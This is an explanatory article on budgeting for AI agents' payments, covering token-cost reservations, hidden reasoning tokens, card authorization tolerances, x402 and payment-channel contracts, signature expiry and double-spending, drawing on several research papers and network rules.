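*Token Budgets* compared reservations with actual costs over 5,190 calls. The static estimator, which applies a fixed margin to the byte count, reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average but only 2.5 times at the median, so a minority of calls with very large holds must have pulled the average up. The paper's summary figure is 4 to 6 times. An adaptive estimator reserved 2.1 times the actual cost at the median without slowing the calls down, which is only a small improvement when compared with the static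 estimator's median rather than the summary figure. Its advantage was larger in another of the paper's comparisons, where calls used 47.5 percent of the money it reserved, against 25.5 percent for the static estimator. The adaptive estimator never reserved too little in a test of 100 prompts.

The most accurate method is to count the input before each call with the provider's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Token Budgets* puts the resulting holds at 1.0 to 1.1 times the actual cost, but each count adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds. An agent that makes 1,000 calls one after another would wait 16 to 29 minutes for counts.

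However, a tokenizer can only count text that already exists. In the example, the exact count lowers the hold from 3.6 to 2.4 cents, which is still 2.7 times the bill because the answer used only a quarter of its output limit. A hold can be close to the bill only when the answer nearly reaches that limit.

### How large holds limit parallel work

Under the ledger rule, the number of tasks an agent can start at once is

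n = ⌊B / h⌋

where B is the available balance, h is the hold for each task, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 10 dollars and 25-cent holds, the agent can start 40 tasks. If each task really costs 5 cents, those 40 will spend only 2 dollars between them, but the other 8 dollars are unavailable while they run. With 5-cent holds, the agent could have started 200.

The unused money returns when the tasks settle, and the agent can then start more tasks. The table assumes that all the tasks in a round start and finish together.

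| Hold for each 5-cent task | Tasks in the first round | Tasks in total | Rounds | Left unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 200 | 200 | 1 | $0.00 |
| $0.10 | 100 | 199 | 8 | $0.05 |
| $0.25 | 40 | 196 | 20 | $0.20 |
| $1.00 | 10 | 181 | 56 | $0.95 |

Over-reserving therefore mainly slows the agent down. With holds five times too large, the agent can still run 196 of the 200 tasks, but it needs 20 rounds instead of one. The money left at the end is always less than one hold. This matters most for small budgets. An agent with 20 cents cannot start a 5-cent task that needs a 25-cent hold.

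A live test in *Token Budgets* shows the same effect. An agent had 40 tasks and a budget of 5 cents, and its software reserved about 5.6 times the actual cost of each call. It completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. At about 0.18 cents per task, the full 5 cents would have paid for 27. Over-reserving accounts for about five of the refusals, and the budget was too small for the other 13.

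All this assumes that unused money comes back quickly. A ledger in the buyer's software can release it as soon as the bill arrives, whereas escrowed deposits stay locked until they are refunded. *Token Budgets* makes a similar distinction between accounts paid in advance and accounts billed later. With 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each, reserving six times the cost commits 3,000 dollars a day for 500 dollars of use. This ties up real money on a prepaid account but is only a ledger entry on an account billed later.

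### Forecasting a whole task

An agent that reserves money one call at a time may run out partway through a task, after already paying for the earlier calls. Its owner may prefer to reserve enough for the whole task at the start, but it is much harder to set an upper limit on the cost of a whole task than on the cost of a single call.

One reason is that the input grows with each call. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that input accounts for most of the cost of coding agents, because each call sends the model the whole conversation so far. Suppose the first call sends 2,000 tokens and each later call sends 1,000 more than the last. Ten calls send 65,000 tokens in total, and twenty send 230,000. At 2 dollars per million tokens, the input costs 13 cents for ten calls and 46 cents for twenty.

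The agent also can't predict its own bill well. In the same study, models inspected each task and forecast their token use before starting. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low, so holds based on these forecasts would often be too small. Human ratings of difficulty don't help much either. About 7 percent of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour.

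*TokenCast*, a forecasting method that learns from records of earlier runs, does better, but not well enough for a hard cap. Its range should contain the actual use 90 percent of the time. Before a task started, the range contained it 82 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the models' own ranges. Once the method could use data from completed calls, coverage rose to 91 percent and the range was half as wide. Updating the forecast after every call took a total of 33 milliseconds for an average run.

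For whole tasks, this supports the hotel's method of opening a moderate hold and raising it when the forecast rises. *TokenCast* also replayed 288 recorded coding runs with different stopping rules. Runs with limits that followed the forecasts used 21 percent fewer tokens than runs with fixed limits, and just as many reached their recorded end, though the replay didn't measure whether the agents had solved the tasks.

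Reserving money in increments can leave several tasks stuck at once. Suppose an agent with 10 dollars starts two tasks with a hold of 4 dollars each, and each task uses up its hold and needs 3 dollars more. Only 2 dollars remain, so both tasks stop, and the agent has spent 8 dollars on unfinished work. If it had reserved 7 dollars for the first task, the ledger keeper would have refused the second, and the agent would have finished the first.

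### Reasoning tokens that the buyer cannot see

Many models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Providers bill for these reasoning tokens but may not show them to the caller. *Token Budgets* puts their number at 5 to 50 times the visible output. In the earlier example, the visible answer was 500 tokens long, a quarter of its permitted length. If the model also produced 5,000 hidden tokens, the output would cost 5.5 cents instead of 0.5, and the whole bill would be 5.9 cents, more than the 3.6 cents held.

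This can happen only if the caller's output limit doesn't count reasoning tokens. According to *Token Budgets*, it doesn't, and the paper's proof excludes reasoning models for that reason. But Ling and colleagues list the ordinary output limit among the settings that bound the total number of tokens, so a buyer has to check how its provider applies the limit.

The final price is hard to predict from the request itself. Ling and colleagues report that 15 to 25 percent of prompts in three collections of real conversations made models use more than five times the usual number of reasoning tokens, although nobody had designed the prompts to do so.

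*Token Budgets* recommends the provider's own limit on reasoning as the first defence, because the provider enforces it on its servers and the client's software cannot bypass it. If the limit is R tokens, the hold becomes

h = I × p + (O + R) × q

With R = 4,000, the hold in the example rises from 3.6 to 7.6 cents. The provider would stop the reasoning at 4,000 tokens instead of 5,000, so the bill with a 500-token answer would be at most 4.9 cents.

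Anthropic's setting is a number of tokens and fits directly into the formula. OpenAI's setting selects a level of effort, so the buyer has to estimate R from past bills. *Token Budgets* reports that first estimates have been wrong by a factor of ten, and that holds were 12 to 40 times the actual cost on workloads with long reasoning. If holds are 20 times the actual cost, an agent with 10 dollars can run only ten 5-cent tasks at once, as in the last row of the table of rounds.

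### Pricing hidden work by visible output

Hidden tokens also cause trouble for a seller that resells a model's output, because the seller pays the provider for every token but may charge its customers according to the visible answer alone. Ling and colleagues proved that no price based only on the visible answer can both be fair to honest buyers and protect the seller from buyers who deliberately provoke long reasoning.

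Let Θ be the largest ratio of hidden to visible tokens that the model can produce for a given request. The same visible answer might cost the seller anything from C_min, with the least hidden reasoning, to C_max, with the most. The theorem assumes that C_max is at least (1 + Θ) × C_min, which is reasonable if hidden and visible tokens cost the same.

The seller sees only the visible answer when it sets the price, so it must charge one price P whatever the hidden reasoning cost. An honest buyer whose request needed little reasoning pays P / C_min times the cost. A manipulative buyer makes the seller spend C_max / P times what it earns. Multiplying the two gives

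(P / C_min) × (C_max / P) = C_max / C_min ≥ 1 + Θ

The price cancels out when the two factors are multiplied, so the seller can only choose how to split the gap with its honest customers. The product is at least 1 + Θ, so the larger factor is at least √(1 + Θ) for any price based only on visible output.

Suppose Θ is 8 and an answer costs the seller between 1 and 9 cents. If the seller charges 1 cent, it can lose 8 cents on a manipulated request, and if it charges 9 cents, some honest buyers pay nine times the cost. The best compromise is 3 cents, or √9, at which the price is at most three times the cost and the cost is at most three times the price.

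The proof is sound but does not establish how large Θ is. Ling and colleagues calibrated Θ for all ten models in their comparison from published research and providers' documentation, rather than measuring it. Their values range from 1.2 to 14.3, which puts the unavoidable gap between 1.5 and 3.9.

The paper's headline ratios are far larger, from 35 to 3,213, because they multiply 1 + Θ by a second factor, V, which is how many times longer the visible answers to adversarial prompts were than the answers to simple factual questions. A seller that charges per visible token already earns more from a longer answer, so V is mainly a danger to sellers with flat prices, which include nearly all sellers on x402.

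V has better evidence, but not for every model. Ling and colleagues measured it on five models, with an average of 226, and estimated it for the other five. Only three of the measured models answered all 30 test prompts, and their average V is about 190. For the other two, both Gemini models, the researchers filled in missing results with averages for the same type of prompt. The record of 3,213, for OpenAI's o3, combines an estimated V with a calibrated Θ.

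A provider's limit on reasoning tokens narrows the pricing gap. If the limit is 4,000 and the visible answer is 500 tokens long, the ratio Θ cannot exceed 8, and a well-chosen price keeps both factors at 3 or below. Ling and colleagues object that such limits restrict the number of tokens but leave the gap open, since an attacker can still push the ratio as high as the limit allows. They are right about the seller's price, but to set a hold the buyer needs only a maximum for the bill, which the limit supplies.

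A hold also gives the seller a way around the theorem. The seller can wait until the work is done and charge for all the tokens, including hidden ones, so that its price no longer depends only on the visible answer. The buyer must trust a token count it cannot check, but a false count can cost it no more than the hold.

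## When the final charge differs from the hold

If a job costs less than its hold, spending stays within the cap and the buyer only has to wait for the difference to be released. If it costs more, a buyer using a card usually pays the excess, because card networks let many merchants charge somewhat more than the issuer approved. In the agent payment protocols, a contract rejects the excess, so the seller doesn't receive it.

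### How the difference returns to the buyer

Suppose an agent's card has a 20-dollar hold for a purchase that ends up costing 14 dollars. Visa requires the merchant to send a reversal for the other 6 dollars within 24 hours of completing the purchase. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) set the same deadline, but the merchant can skip the reversal if it submits the final charge within that time. Once the issuer matches a reversal to the original request, it has 60 minutes to release the money.

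Visa's *Authorization and reversal processing best practices for merchants* warns that missing or inconsistent data may prevent the issuer from matching a charge with its hold. If that happens, the 14-dollar charge posts while the 20-dollar hold stays open, and the purchase takes up 34 dollars of the agent's budget. Since October 2025, Mastercard has required the merchant's bank to repeat one identifier in every message about a purchase. From 23 October 2026, Mastercard is also due to require issuers in the US and Canada to be able to receive matching data with the final charge, according to Marqeta's *October 2026 card network articles under development*.

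When an order ships in parts, Mastercard's rules let the merchant's bank mark each partial charge as either one of several or the last. If a 20-dollar order settles as 8 dollars and then 6, the bank can mark the second charge as the last so that the issuer knows to release the remaining 6 dollars. Without that mark, the 6 dollars stay on hold until the merchant sends a reversal.

Even when a hold is released correctly, an agent can exceed its cap if its software records the release before the final charge. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* describes two entries at capture, one that releases the held amount and one that deducts the final charge. Suppose five 20-dollar holds fill a 100-dollar cap and one of them settles at 14 dollars. After recording the release, the software briefly shows 20 dollars available and may approve another 20-dollar purchase. The 14-dollar charge then brings the total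 of charges and holds to 114 dollars. To prevent this, the software has to apply both entries in one step.

### How much more a card merchant may charge

Visa's basic rule is that the final charge must match the authorized amount, but its 2024 rules list several exceptions.

| Merchant or purchase | Largest permitted excess |
|---|---|
| Taxis, restaurants, bars, fast food, hairdressers and spas | 20 percent |
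| Hotels and cruise lines | 15 percent |
| Vehicle rental | 15 percent or 75 dollars, whichever is greater |
| Other purchases that the cardholder starts without presenting the card, such as online orders | 15 percent |

The payment processor Checkout.com still listed the same limits in *Overcapture a payment*, a merchant guide it updated in May 2026. In the guide's example, a merchant with a 100-dollar authorization submits a capture for 120 dollars. The issuer gets no new request to approve, and the cardholder sees a single charge. Checkout.com, the merchant's own processor, enforces the limit by rejecting captures above it.

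Agents mostly shop online, where the last row of the table normally applies. That row covers only purchases that count as started by the cardholder. If a merchant starts a charge on a stored card, as with a subscription, that row does not allow the merchant to charge more than the hold.

Some of the tolerance is for tips. Visa's estimates exclude tips, so a tip usually comes on top of the hold. Mastercard requires the authorization request for an online purchase to include any tip. It lets merchants add up to 20 percent afterwards only for some in-person payments, such as those with a signature. Hotels and car rental companies cannot exceed the authorized amount and must request an increment to charge more. When a merchant marks an authorization as final, the charge must equal it. According to Evolved's *Mastercard Transaction Processing Excellence Program*, Mastercard has a compliance category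 for final authorizations that don't match the charge in amount or currency.

Mastercard has separate provisions for the United States, but the only Mastercard exception Checkout.com lists lets US restaurants and fast-food outlets charge up to 20 percent more than the hold on cards issued in the US. So for most online purchases, a Mastercard hold is a tighter ceiling than a Visa hold.

In the European Economic Area (EEA), Visa requires the charge to match the authorization, so a merchant has to request more at the start if the price may rise. Elavon's *Card brand changes February 2021* (2021) describes the change to this rule, which also gave all online merchants in the area access to pre-authorizations, previously available only in travel and entertainment. UK merchants could still charge up to 15 percent more than the authorized amount at the time, and Visa's current rules exclude only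 the EEA from that allowance. An EEA merchant that expects a 20-dollar order to reach 23 dollars has to put 23 on hold. The buyer has less money available in the meantime, but the hold covers the whole charge.

An issuer can also remove the tolerance by approving only part of a request. If the agent has 12 dollars left and a merchant asks for 20, the issuer may approve 12, provided the merchant's system supports partial approvals. Both networks' rules then limit the final charge to 12 dollars.

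### Exchange rates

A purchase in a foreign currency can exceed its hold even if the merchant charges exactly the authorized amount. Visa converts the final charge into the issuer's currency when it processes the charge, and the exchange rate may have changed since the hold was placed. Suppose an agent with a US card buys something for 25 Canadian dollars. At a rate of 0.72 the hold is 18 US dollars, but if the rate rises to 0.74 before Visa processes the charge, the charge is 18.50.

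The two effects can combine. If the merchant also uses its 15 percent tolerance, it charges 28.75 Canadian dollars. At the new rate, that is 21.28 US dollars, or 18 percent above the hold. A budget in US dollars cannot fully protect against exchange-rate changes, because they have no fixed limit like the one on a merchant's tolerance.

Some merchants offer to charge in the card's own currency instead. Mastercard's rules cover this service, in which the merchant or its bank sets the exchange rate. If the agent accepts the offer on a US dollar card, the hold and the charge are both in dollars, and later changes in the exchange rate don't affect either one. The agent should compare the offered rate with others before accepting.

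### Five 20-dollar holds under a 100-dollar cap

The limits an owner sets on an agent's card apply when the issuer decides whether to approve a purchase, but not when the merchant captures the final charge. According to Stripe, captures of approved authorizations always succeed, regardless of spending controls or the card's status. Deactivating the card therefore stops new purchases but doesn't prevent those already approved from settling.

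Airwallex, a payments company, lets businesses issue cards that draw on a wallet. According to its *Handle Overcaptures*, the card networks require Airwallex to honour charges within the permitted tolerance, even when they exceed the card's spending limit or push the wallet's balance below zero. Airwallex advises customers to keep extra money in the wallet to prevent a negative balance, but the amount in the wallet then no longer caps spending.

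An agent with a 100-dollar cap can open five 20-dollar holds with online merchants. If each merchant then charges 15 percent more than its hold, every purchase settles at 23 dollars and the total is 115 dollars.

A smaller limit restores the cap. Let r be the largest tolerance, L the real cap and M the limit that the ledger keeper uses. When the ledger keeper approves the latest hold, the charges so far and the open holds satisfy P + ΣH ≤ M. If every open hold then settles at its maximum, the total is

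P + (1 + r) × ΣH ≤ (1 + r) × (P + ΣH) ≤ (1 + r) × M

If a final charge can exceed its hold by up to a fraction r, the ledger keeper must limit total holds to M = L / (1 + r) to keep total charges within the cap L. For a 100-dollar cap and a 15 percent tolerance, M is 86.95 dollars, rounded down to the cent. Only four 20-dollar holds fit within that limit, and together they can settle at no more than 92 dollars. With a 20 percent tolerance, M would be 83.33 dollars.

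The smaller limit is easy to set on a card, but it leaves part of the budget unusable when merchants don't use the tolerance. If the first four purchases settle at exactly 20 dollars, the agent has only 6.95 left, although it has spent only 80 of its 100 dollars. A better method is for the owner's software to keep the limit at 100 and count each open hold at 1.15 times its amount. After the same four purchases, the agent then has 20 dollars left, enough for a hold of 17.39. Mastercard similarly lets issuers include the 20 percent tolerance for tips in the hold on a restaurant bill, where that tolerance applies.

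Both methods fail for vehicle rentals because Visa's rule lets the final charge exceed the hold by 15 percent or 75 dollars, whichever is greater. Five 20-dollar holds could therefore settle at 475 dollars. Software that counts holds at their maximum has to add 75 dollars to each rental hold below 500 dollars, and an owner who uses a simple card limit should probably keep the agent from renting cars with that card.

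### Charges without an approval

A forced capture, also called a force post, is a final charge that the merchant submits without an approved authorization. The issuer has no request to decline and no hold to compare with the charge.

No multiplier can account for a charge that has no hold. Counting a hold at 1.15 times its amount works because the excess is a fraction of the hold, but 1.15 times zero is zero. If an agent has already spent its full 100 dollars and a merchant forces through another 50, the total is 150, whatever limit the ledger keeper used. Charges that arrive after a hold has expired cause a similar problem.

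Some charges are legitimate without immediate approval. Visa exempts purchases below certain amounts and lets merchants request authorization later, generally within 24 hours, if they lose their connection. Mastercard exempts some small payments that the card's chip approves offline. Most exemptions apply to shops and public transport, so an agent that buys online should rarely encounter them.

Merchants have a small financial reason to avoid forced captures. Since April 2026, Mastercard has billed 9 cents for each charge submitted without an approved authorization, according to Leitman (2026), who writes about network fees for the firm CardTraq. The fee may discourage sloppy processing, but it is less than 0.2% of a 50-dollar charge.

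When the card network approves a purchase in the issuer's place, as in Stripe's timeouts, the purchase can also bypass the agent's budget ledger. Mastercard requires its issuers to use such a stand-in service and makes them liable for the purchases the service approves.

### When the contract refuses the excess

The contracts behind the agent payment protocols allow no such tolerance, so five payments capped at 20 dollars each cannot total 115 dollars. If the work under one of those caps costs 23 dollars, the seller can collect at most 20.

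The seller can also end up with nothing. Ling and colleagues describe a buyer who sends a very long request, or asks for a very long answer, when little of its signed allowance remains. Such a request passes thirdweb's minimum check, which has a floor of a tenth of a cent. Suppose 1 cent remains and the seller charges a millionth of a dollar per token, the price in the researchers' test. If the seller streams a 20,000-token answer and then submits a charge for the 2 cents it costs, the contract rejects the entire charge.

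The seller has delivered 2 cents' worth of output for no payment, and the buyer still has its 1-cent allowance. The buyer can try this again until the signature expires, by default after 24 hours. Ling and colleagues report that the seller loses close to 100 percent of the output delivered this way. The method works with a single request, so it doesn't depend on a race between requests.

The seller could reduce the loss by charging the 1 cent that remains, since the scheme allows any amount up to the maximum. It could also stop the answer at 10,000 tokens, when the allowance is used up, as a fuel pump stops at its limit. Under the x402 specification, the facilitator checks the wallet's balance against the full maximum rather than a small minimum. A single request can then cost more than the seller can collect only if the seller lets the work exceed that maximum or the wallet loses money before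 the seller charges it.

A buyer can also reduce the final charge to zero by disconnecting before the seller's software starts settlement. Ling and colleagues did this after 500 tokens and paid nothing in every trial.

The paper proposes three ways to protect the seller from a buyer who takes the answer without paying. The seller can withhold the answer until the payment settles, but then the buyer can't read the output as it is generated. It can require the buyer to put the maximum charge in escrow before the answer begins. Or it can settle at regular checkpoints during the answer and stop if a payment fails, so that it loses at most the payment for the output since the last checkpoint.

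Checkpoints have a cost too. Let T be the average length of an answer, c the cost of a checkpoint, p the price per token and D the number of tokens between checkpoints. The possible loss is p × D and the cost of the checkpoints is c × T / D. Their sum is smallest when

D = √(T × c / p)

Ling and colleagues tested checkpoints every 1,000 tokens, which limited the loss to 0.1 cents per interruption. Their full set of defences raised blockchain fees by about 0.2 cents per settlement. If a checkpoint costs that much, the formula gives an interval of about 2,160 tokens for their typical 2,340-token call, or roughly one checkpoint per answer. Settling more often than that costs more than it saves when output is cheap.

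The reported speed of 8 milliseconds per checkpoint almost certainly excludes waiting for confirmation, because the blockchain took a median of 1.1 seconds to settle a payment. A seller that continues before confirmation can lose more than one interval's output. MPP sessions avoid the wait by using deposits and vouchers.

### Who pays the excess

| Payment method | What happens to a price above the approved amount | Who bears the excess |
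|---|---|---|
| Card, within the network's tolerance | The charge succeeds | The account's owner |
| Card, above the tolerance or without approval | The charge may reach the account, and the issuer can dispute it | The owner at first, the merchant if the dispute succeeds |
| x402 "upto" | The contract rejects the charge | The seller, which may lose the whole price if it doesn't submit a lower amount |
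| x402 "batch-settlement" and MPP sessions | The seller can collect only up to the latest voucher | The seller |
| Commerce Payments Protocol | The contract rejects captures above the authorized total | The seller, unless the buyer signs for more |

The contracts are clearly better for an owner who wants a hard cap. The seller can protect itself more easily than a card owner can, because the seller controls when the work stops.

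### Getting the money back on a card

According to Checkout.com's *Visa update new authorization processing timeframes*, an issuer can now use the same Visa dispute condition when a merchant failed to get a required authorization, charged more than the authorized amount or processed the charge too late. A forced capture of 50 dollars would normally qualify, but a 23-dollar charge on a 20-dollar online authorization probably would not, because Visa's rules permit the difference. Airwallex tells its customers to dispute an overcapture if they recognise it as fraudulent.

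Someone also has to notice the excess. If an agent makes hundreds of small purchases, its owner needs software that compares every charge with its hold. Even a successful dispute returns the money only after the charge has exceeded the cap.

The European Union's second payment services directive, adopted in 2015, gives payers additional rights when a merchant starts a card payment before the exact amount is known. The bank may block money only if the payer has agreed to the exact sum to be blocked, and must release it without undue delay once it learns the final amount. If the payer agreed to a payment without a stated amount, and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected, they have eight weeks to ask for a refund. The bank then has ten business days to pay or explain its refusal.

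The refund right has limited use for agents. A 3-dollar excess on a 20-dollar purchase is hardly unexpected, and the payer cannot base a claim on exchange rates if the bank applied the agreed reference rate. Banks can also exclude the right in contracts with businesses, which run many of the agents. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a regulation to replace these rules.

In the United States, whether the owner can contest a higher final charge depends partly on whether the agent agreed to it, as it might by adding a tip or accepting a more expensive substitute without asking. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a summary of the US rules by the law firm Goodwin, explains that a consumer who gives an agent access to a bank account has generally authorized its transfers, even those that go beyond the consumer's instructions. The test for credit cards is also broad, and asks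 whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. Credit card holders can still dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and the merchant usually bears that loss.

The owner may have a better claim against the company that provides the agent. Visa requires such companies to register, verify the user's instructions and enforce controls that match them. But Goodwin considers the law on such disputes unsettled and expects courts to decide them case by case. An owner who has recorded a maximum that includes tips and fees can more easily show that the agent exceeded it.

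A purchase on a US debit card can lead to an overdraft fee even when the charge equals the hold. Suppose an account contains $100 and the bank approves a $60 purchase by the agent. Before the purchase settles, a $70 bill reduces the balance to $30. The purchase then takes the balance to -$30, and the bank may charge an overdraft fee. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, warned banks that overdraft fees were likely unfair if the account had enough money when the purchase was approved. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025. An owner can reduce the risk by giving the agent an account that no other payments draw on and by asking the bank to decline overdrafts.

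## Expiry, release and late settlement

Card holds expire so that money doesn't stay on hold indefinitely if a merchant forgets to release it or the release message gets lost. A merchant can sometimes still charge after the hold has expired. If an agent's software frees the money while a charge can still arrive, the agent can spend the same dollar twice.

### Two time limits on a card

The issuer decides when to return held money to the available balance, while the card network decides how long the merchant has to submit the final charge. These two periods don't have to end on the same day. Visa's *Authorization Framework Will Be Updated To Simplify Authorization Processing Time Frames* (2023) sets out the network's limits since 13 April 2024:

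| Type of sale | Days from authorization to charge |
|---|---|
| Hotels, cruise lines and vehicle rental, with an estimated authorization | 30 |
| Other rentals, such as boats, tools and clothing, with an estimated authorization | 10 |
| Purchases that the cardholder starts without presenting the card, such as online orders | 10 |
| Most other purchases in person | 5 |
| Charges that the merchant starts, such as subscriptions | 5 |

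Visa previously gave the merchant one period to complete the sale and the merchant's bank another to process it. The new limits cover both steps. Visa also began sending the issuer an expected date for the final charge, which helps the issuer decide how long to hold the money.

Revolut, which processes card payments for merchants, lists 30 days for most Mastercard pre-authorizations and 7 days for final authorizations. It requires merchants to capture one day earlier to leave time for processing. Revolut gives most Visa merchants 7 days, even though Visa allows 10 for online orders. Another merchant's processor may allow the full 10 days, so an agent's owner can't rely on the shorter period.

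Suppose an agent opens a 20-dollar hold with an online shop on 1 March and the issuer releases the money after seven days. If the shop charges the card on 10 March, the charge is on time under Visa's rules, but the agent has had two days to spend the 20 dollars elsewhere.

A charge submitted after the network's time limit may still reach the account, but the issuer can dispute it, according to TD's notice to merchants, *Changes to Visa Rules on Maximum Allowed Time Frames*. The limit therefore mainly determines who bears the cost of a late charge.

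### Reversals and the fuel pump's second message

Under Visa's rules, a merchant has 24 hours to reverse the whole hold after learning that a sale won't go ahead, the same deadline as for reversing the unused part of a hold after a completed sale. Even if every merchant complies, an agent that books five 100-dollar hotel rooms and cancels four may have 400 dollars on hold for another day.

Visa and Mastercard both impose fees for holds that merchants leave unresolved. In the US, Visa bills a misuse fee for approvals that it cannot match to a charge. PayPal's *April 2026 Release Guide* (2026) lists changes to Mastercard's criteria for pre-authorizations that merchants neither charge nor reverse, effective in April 2026 in the US and several other regions. It also lists new EU pricing for these pre-authorizations from October.

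Fuel pumps can correct an estimated hold more quickly. After the driver finishes, the station sends a confirmation message with the actual amount, so the issuer can reduce a $175 hold to, say, $42 before the final charge arrives. Visa set 24 October 2026 as the date for extending this message from automated pumps to service stations in general.

A seller of AI services could report its price as soon as the work ends and collect the money later. But the report wouldn't lower the maximum the buyer signed for, so the buyer's ledger should keep counting that maximum until the charge settles or the seller can no longer use the signature.

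### How long a signature stays valid

An x402 payment signature includes time limits. According to Fireblocks' *x402 Protocol Reference*, one common transfer method uses the fields "validAfter" and "validBefore" for the start and end of the valid period. Another, which "upto" payments use, has a "deadline" field. The server's price quote also has a timeout, which is 300 seconds in Fireblocks' example. *Exact Scheme*, the x402 specification for fixed-price payments, gives an example with a 60-second timeout and a signature valid for 65 seconds.

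Other signatures last far longer. thirdweb's are valid for 24 hours by default, and Circle, the company that issues USDC, requires at least three days. Circle needs the time because it settles many payments in one blockchain transaction. Circle's *How batched settlement works* describes a buyer, Alice, who has deposited 100 dollars and signs a 10-dollar payment. When the seller submits Alice's signature, Circle locks the 10 dollars and her available balance falls to 90 dollars. The seller provides the service immediately, and the money moves on the blockchain later.

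Circle's lock works like a hold, but it starts only when the seller submits the signature. Until then, Alice's balance still shows 100 dollars, so her software has to subtract the 10 dollars as soon as she signs. Circle's *How-to* for signing payments uses a five-day validity period in its example and says the service rejects anything under three days.

Sellers on other systems may also settle long after the work is done. OKX's *HTTP API*, the documentation for the cryptocurrency exchange's payment service, explains that a successful reply to a settlement request means only that OKX has accepted and queued the payment.

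An agent's software usually waits much less than a day for a web server to reply. If it gives up after a minute, it may record the purchase as failed while the seller still has a valid signature.

Even a failure message doesn't prove that the payment failed. Ling and colleagues describe facilitators that stop waiting before the blockchain has confirmed a transaction and report that settlement failed, but the transaction then goes through. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) warns against a similar mistake in systems that control withdrawals from cryptocurrency exchanges. A single server's report of no transaction isn't enough reason to return the amount to the budget.

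### Spending the same dollar twice

Suppose an owner gives an agent a 1-dollar budget for a task and the wallet contains 5 dollars. The agent's software gives up on a request after 60 seconds, but its signatures stay valid for 24 hours. As before, P is the total of charges, ΣH the total of open holds and A the available balance.

| Time | Event | P | ΣH | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The agent signs a 1-dollar ceiling for seller X | 0 | 1 | 0 |
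| 12:01:00 | X hasn't replied, so the software frees the dollar | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 12:01:05 | The agent signs a 1-dollar ceiling for seller Y | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12:01:20 | Y charges 1 dollar | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15:00:00 | X charges 1 dollar for work whose result got lost on the way | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The agent has spent 2 dollars on a 1-dollar budget, although both sellers did the work and charged within their ceilings. The software made the mistake at 12:01:00, when it treated its own timeout as the end of X's right to charge.

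Paper cheques have the same problem. *ActWithin* (2026), a study of payments that agents make in batches, cites an audit of the City University of New York. The university issued a replacement for a 544-dollar cheque, but somebody cashed the original before the bank stopped it, and the university never recovered the money.

### When it is safe to free the money

The software should free a hold only after the last moment at which a charge could still be accepted, plus the time it takes to confirm whether one was. For a signature with a fixed deadline, the calculation needs three values:

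- E is the deadline in the signature.
- δ is the largest possible difference between the software's clock and the blockchain's.
- F is the longest time a transaction takes to become final after the blockchain has included it.

The earliest safe time to free the money is

R = E + δ + F

The contract rejects any charge made after E on the blockchain's clock. On the software's clock, the last valid charge must therefore occur by E + δ and become final by E + δ + F. At time R, the blockchain's final record contains every charge the signature can ever produce. If the record contains no charge, the software can free the whole hold. If it contains a charge c against a hold h, the software adds c to P and frees h − c.

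If a signature is valid for 65 seconds from 12:00:00, δ is 30 seconds and F is 60 seconds, the software can free the money at 12:02:35. With the 24-hour signature in the table, it would have to wait until 12:01:30 the next day and would refuse the purchase from Y.

The software can release the money earlier if the blockchain shows that the signature has become unusable. A final charge makes the signature unusable under the x402 specification, where each signature works only once, but not under thirdweb's scheme. Syed and colleagues also allow release after the buyer invalidates a signature on the blockchain, if the chain supports this.

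Stopping the agent isn't enough. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TrustBound*, give the example of a business that pauses its agent after a 200-dollar hotel payment times out. The request may still be waiting at the payment provider and go through minutes later. Using the proof-checking language Lean, they proved that no further payment can occur if three things hold:

1. The payment service records each payment before giving anyone the power to execute it.
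2. The service then stops accepting new payments.
3. No permission from before the stop can still produce a charge.

That only rules out future charges. The hotel may already have charged the 200 dollars without the business knowing, so the service also has to find out what happened to each recorded payment before it can free the budget. In the researchers' tests, client programs that only retried or checked the saved status resolved none of their eight cases, while programs that had the service look up the outcome at the provider resolved six.

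Long signatures make this caution expensive. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests an hour, each with a 10-cent ceiling, and one request in a hundred ends without a clear outcome. That adds 1 dollar of unresolved holds every hour. If these signatures go unused until they expire, the amount tied up at any time depends on how long they last:

| Signature valid for | Money tied up |
|---|---|
| 65 seconds, plus 90 seconds to confirm | about 4 cents |
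| 24 hours | about $24 |
| 3 days | about $72 |

A buyer should therefore sign for the shortest period that covers the work and its settlement.

The formula has no reliable value for E for cards, because a charge can arrive after the network's limit. An owner can keep counting a 20-dollar online hold against the budget for Visa's full 10 days plus a few more, even if the issuer has already released the money. This covers charges that arrive on time and some of the late ones. For the rest, the owner needs spare room in the budget or must rely on a dispute.

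### Closing a payment channel

A buyer who closes a payment channel must wait before withdrawing the deposit, so that the seller can first submit its latest voucher. OKX's *Pay-as-you-go* describes a 15-minute wait, after which the seller loses any amount it hasn't claimed.

Suppose a channel has a 10-dollar deposit, the latest voucher is for 7 dollars, and the seller has already collected 4 dollars. If the buyer asks to close the channel and signs nothing more, the seller can still collect 3 dollars. The software can immediately return the other 3 dollars, which no voucher covers, to the agent's budget. But all 6 remaining dollars stay in the contract until the channel closes, so the agent can spend the freed amount only if its wallet has other money.

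The waiting period determines how long a seller's server can be down before the seller risks losing money. An OKX seller could lose its unclaimed vouchers in a 20-minute outage, whereas the x402 Foundation's sample setting gives sellers 24 hours. The longer period can also keep the buyer's deposit locked for a day. OKX recommends settling regularly, for example every few minutes, which reduces how much a seller can lose.

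### Work delivered but not paid for

A seller can also lose money if it accepts more requests than its facilitator can settle. Ling and colleagues sent 50 requests per second to a thirdweb deployment whose default limit was 10 settlements per second. The server answered all 50 requests but collected payment for only 5, receiving about 0.2 cents for output worth about 1.5 cents. When the limit blocked every settlement, the researchers got all 50 answers without paying.

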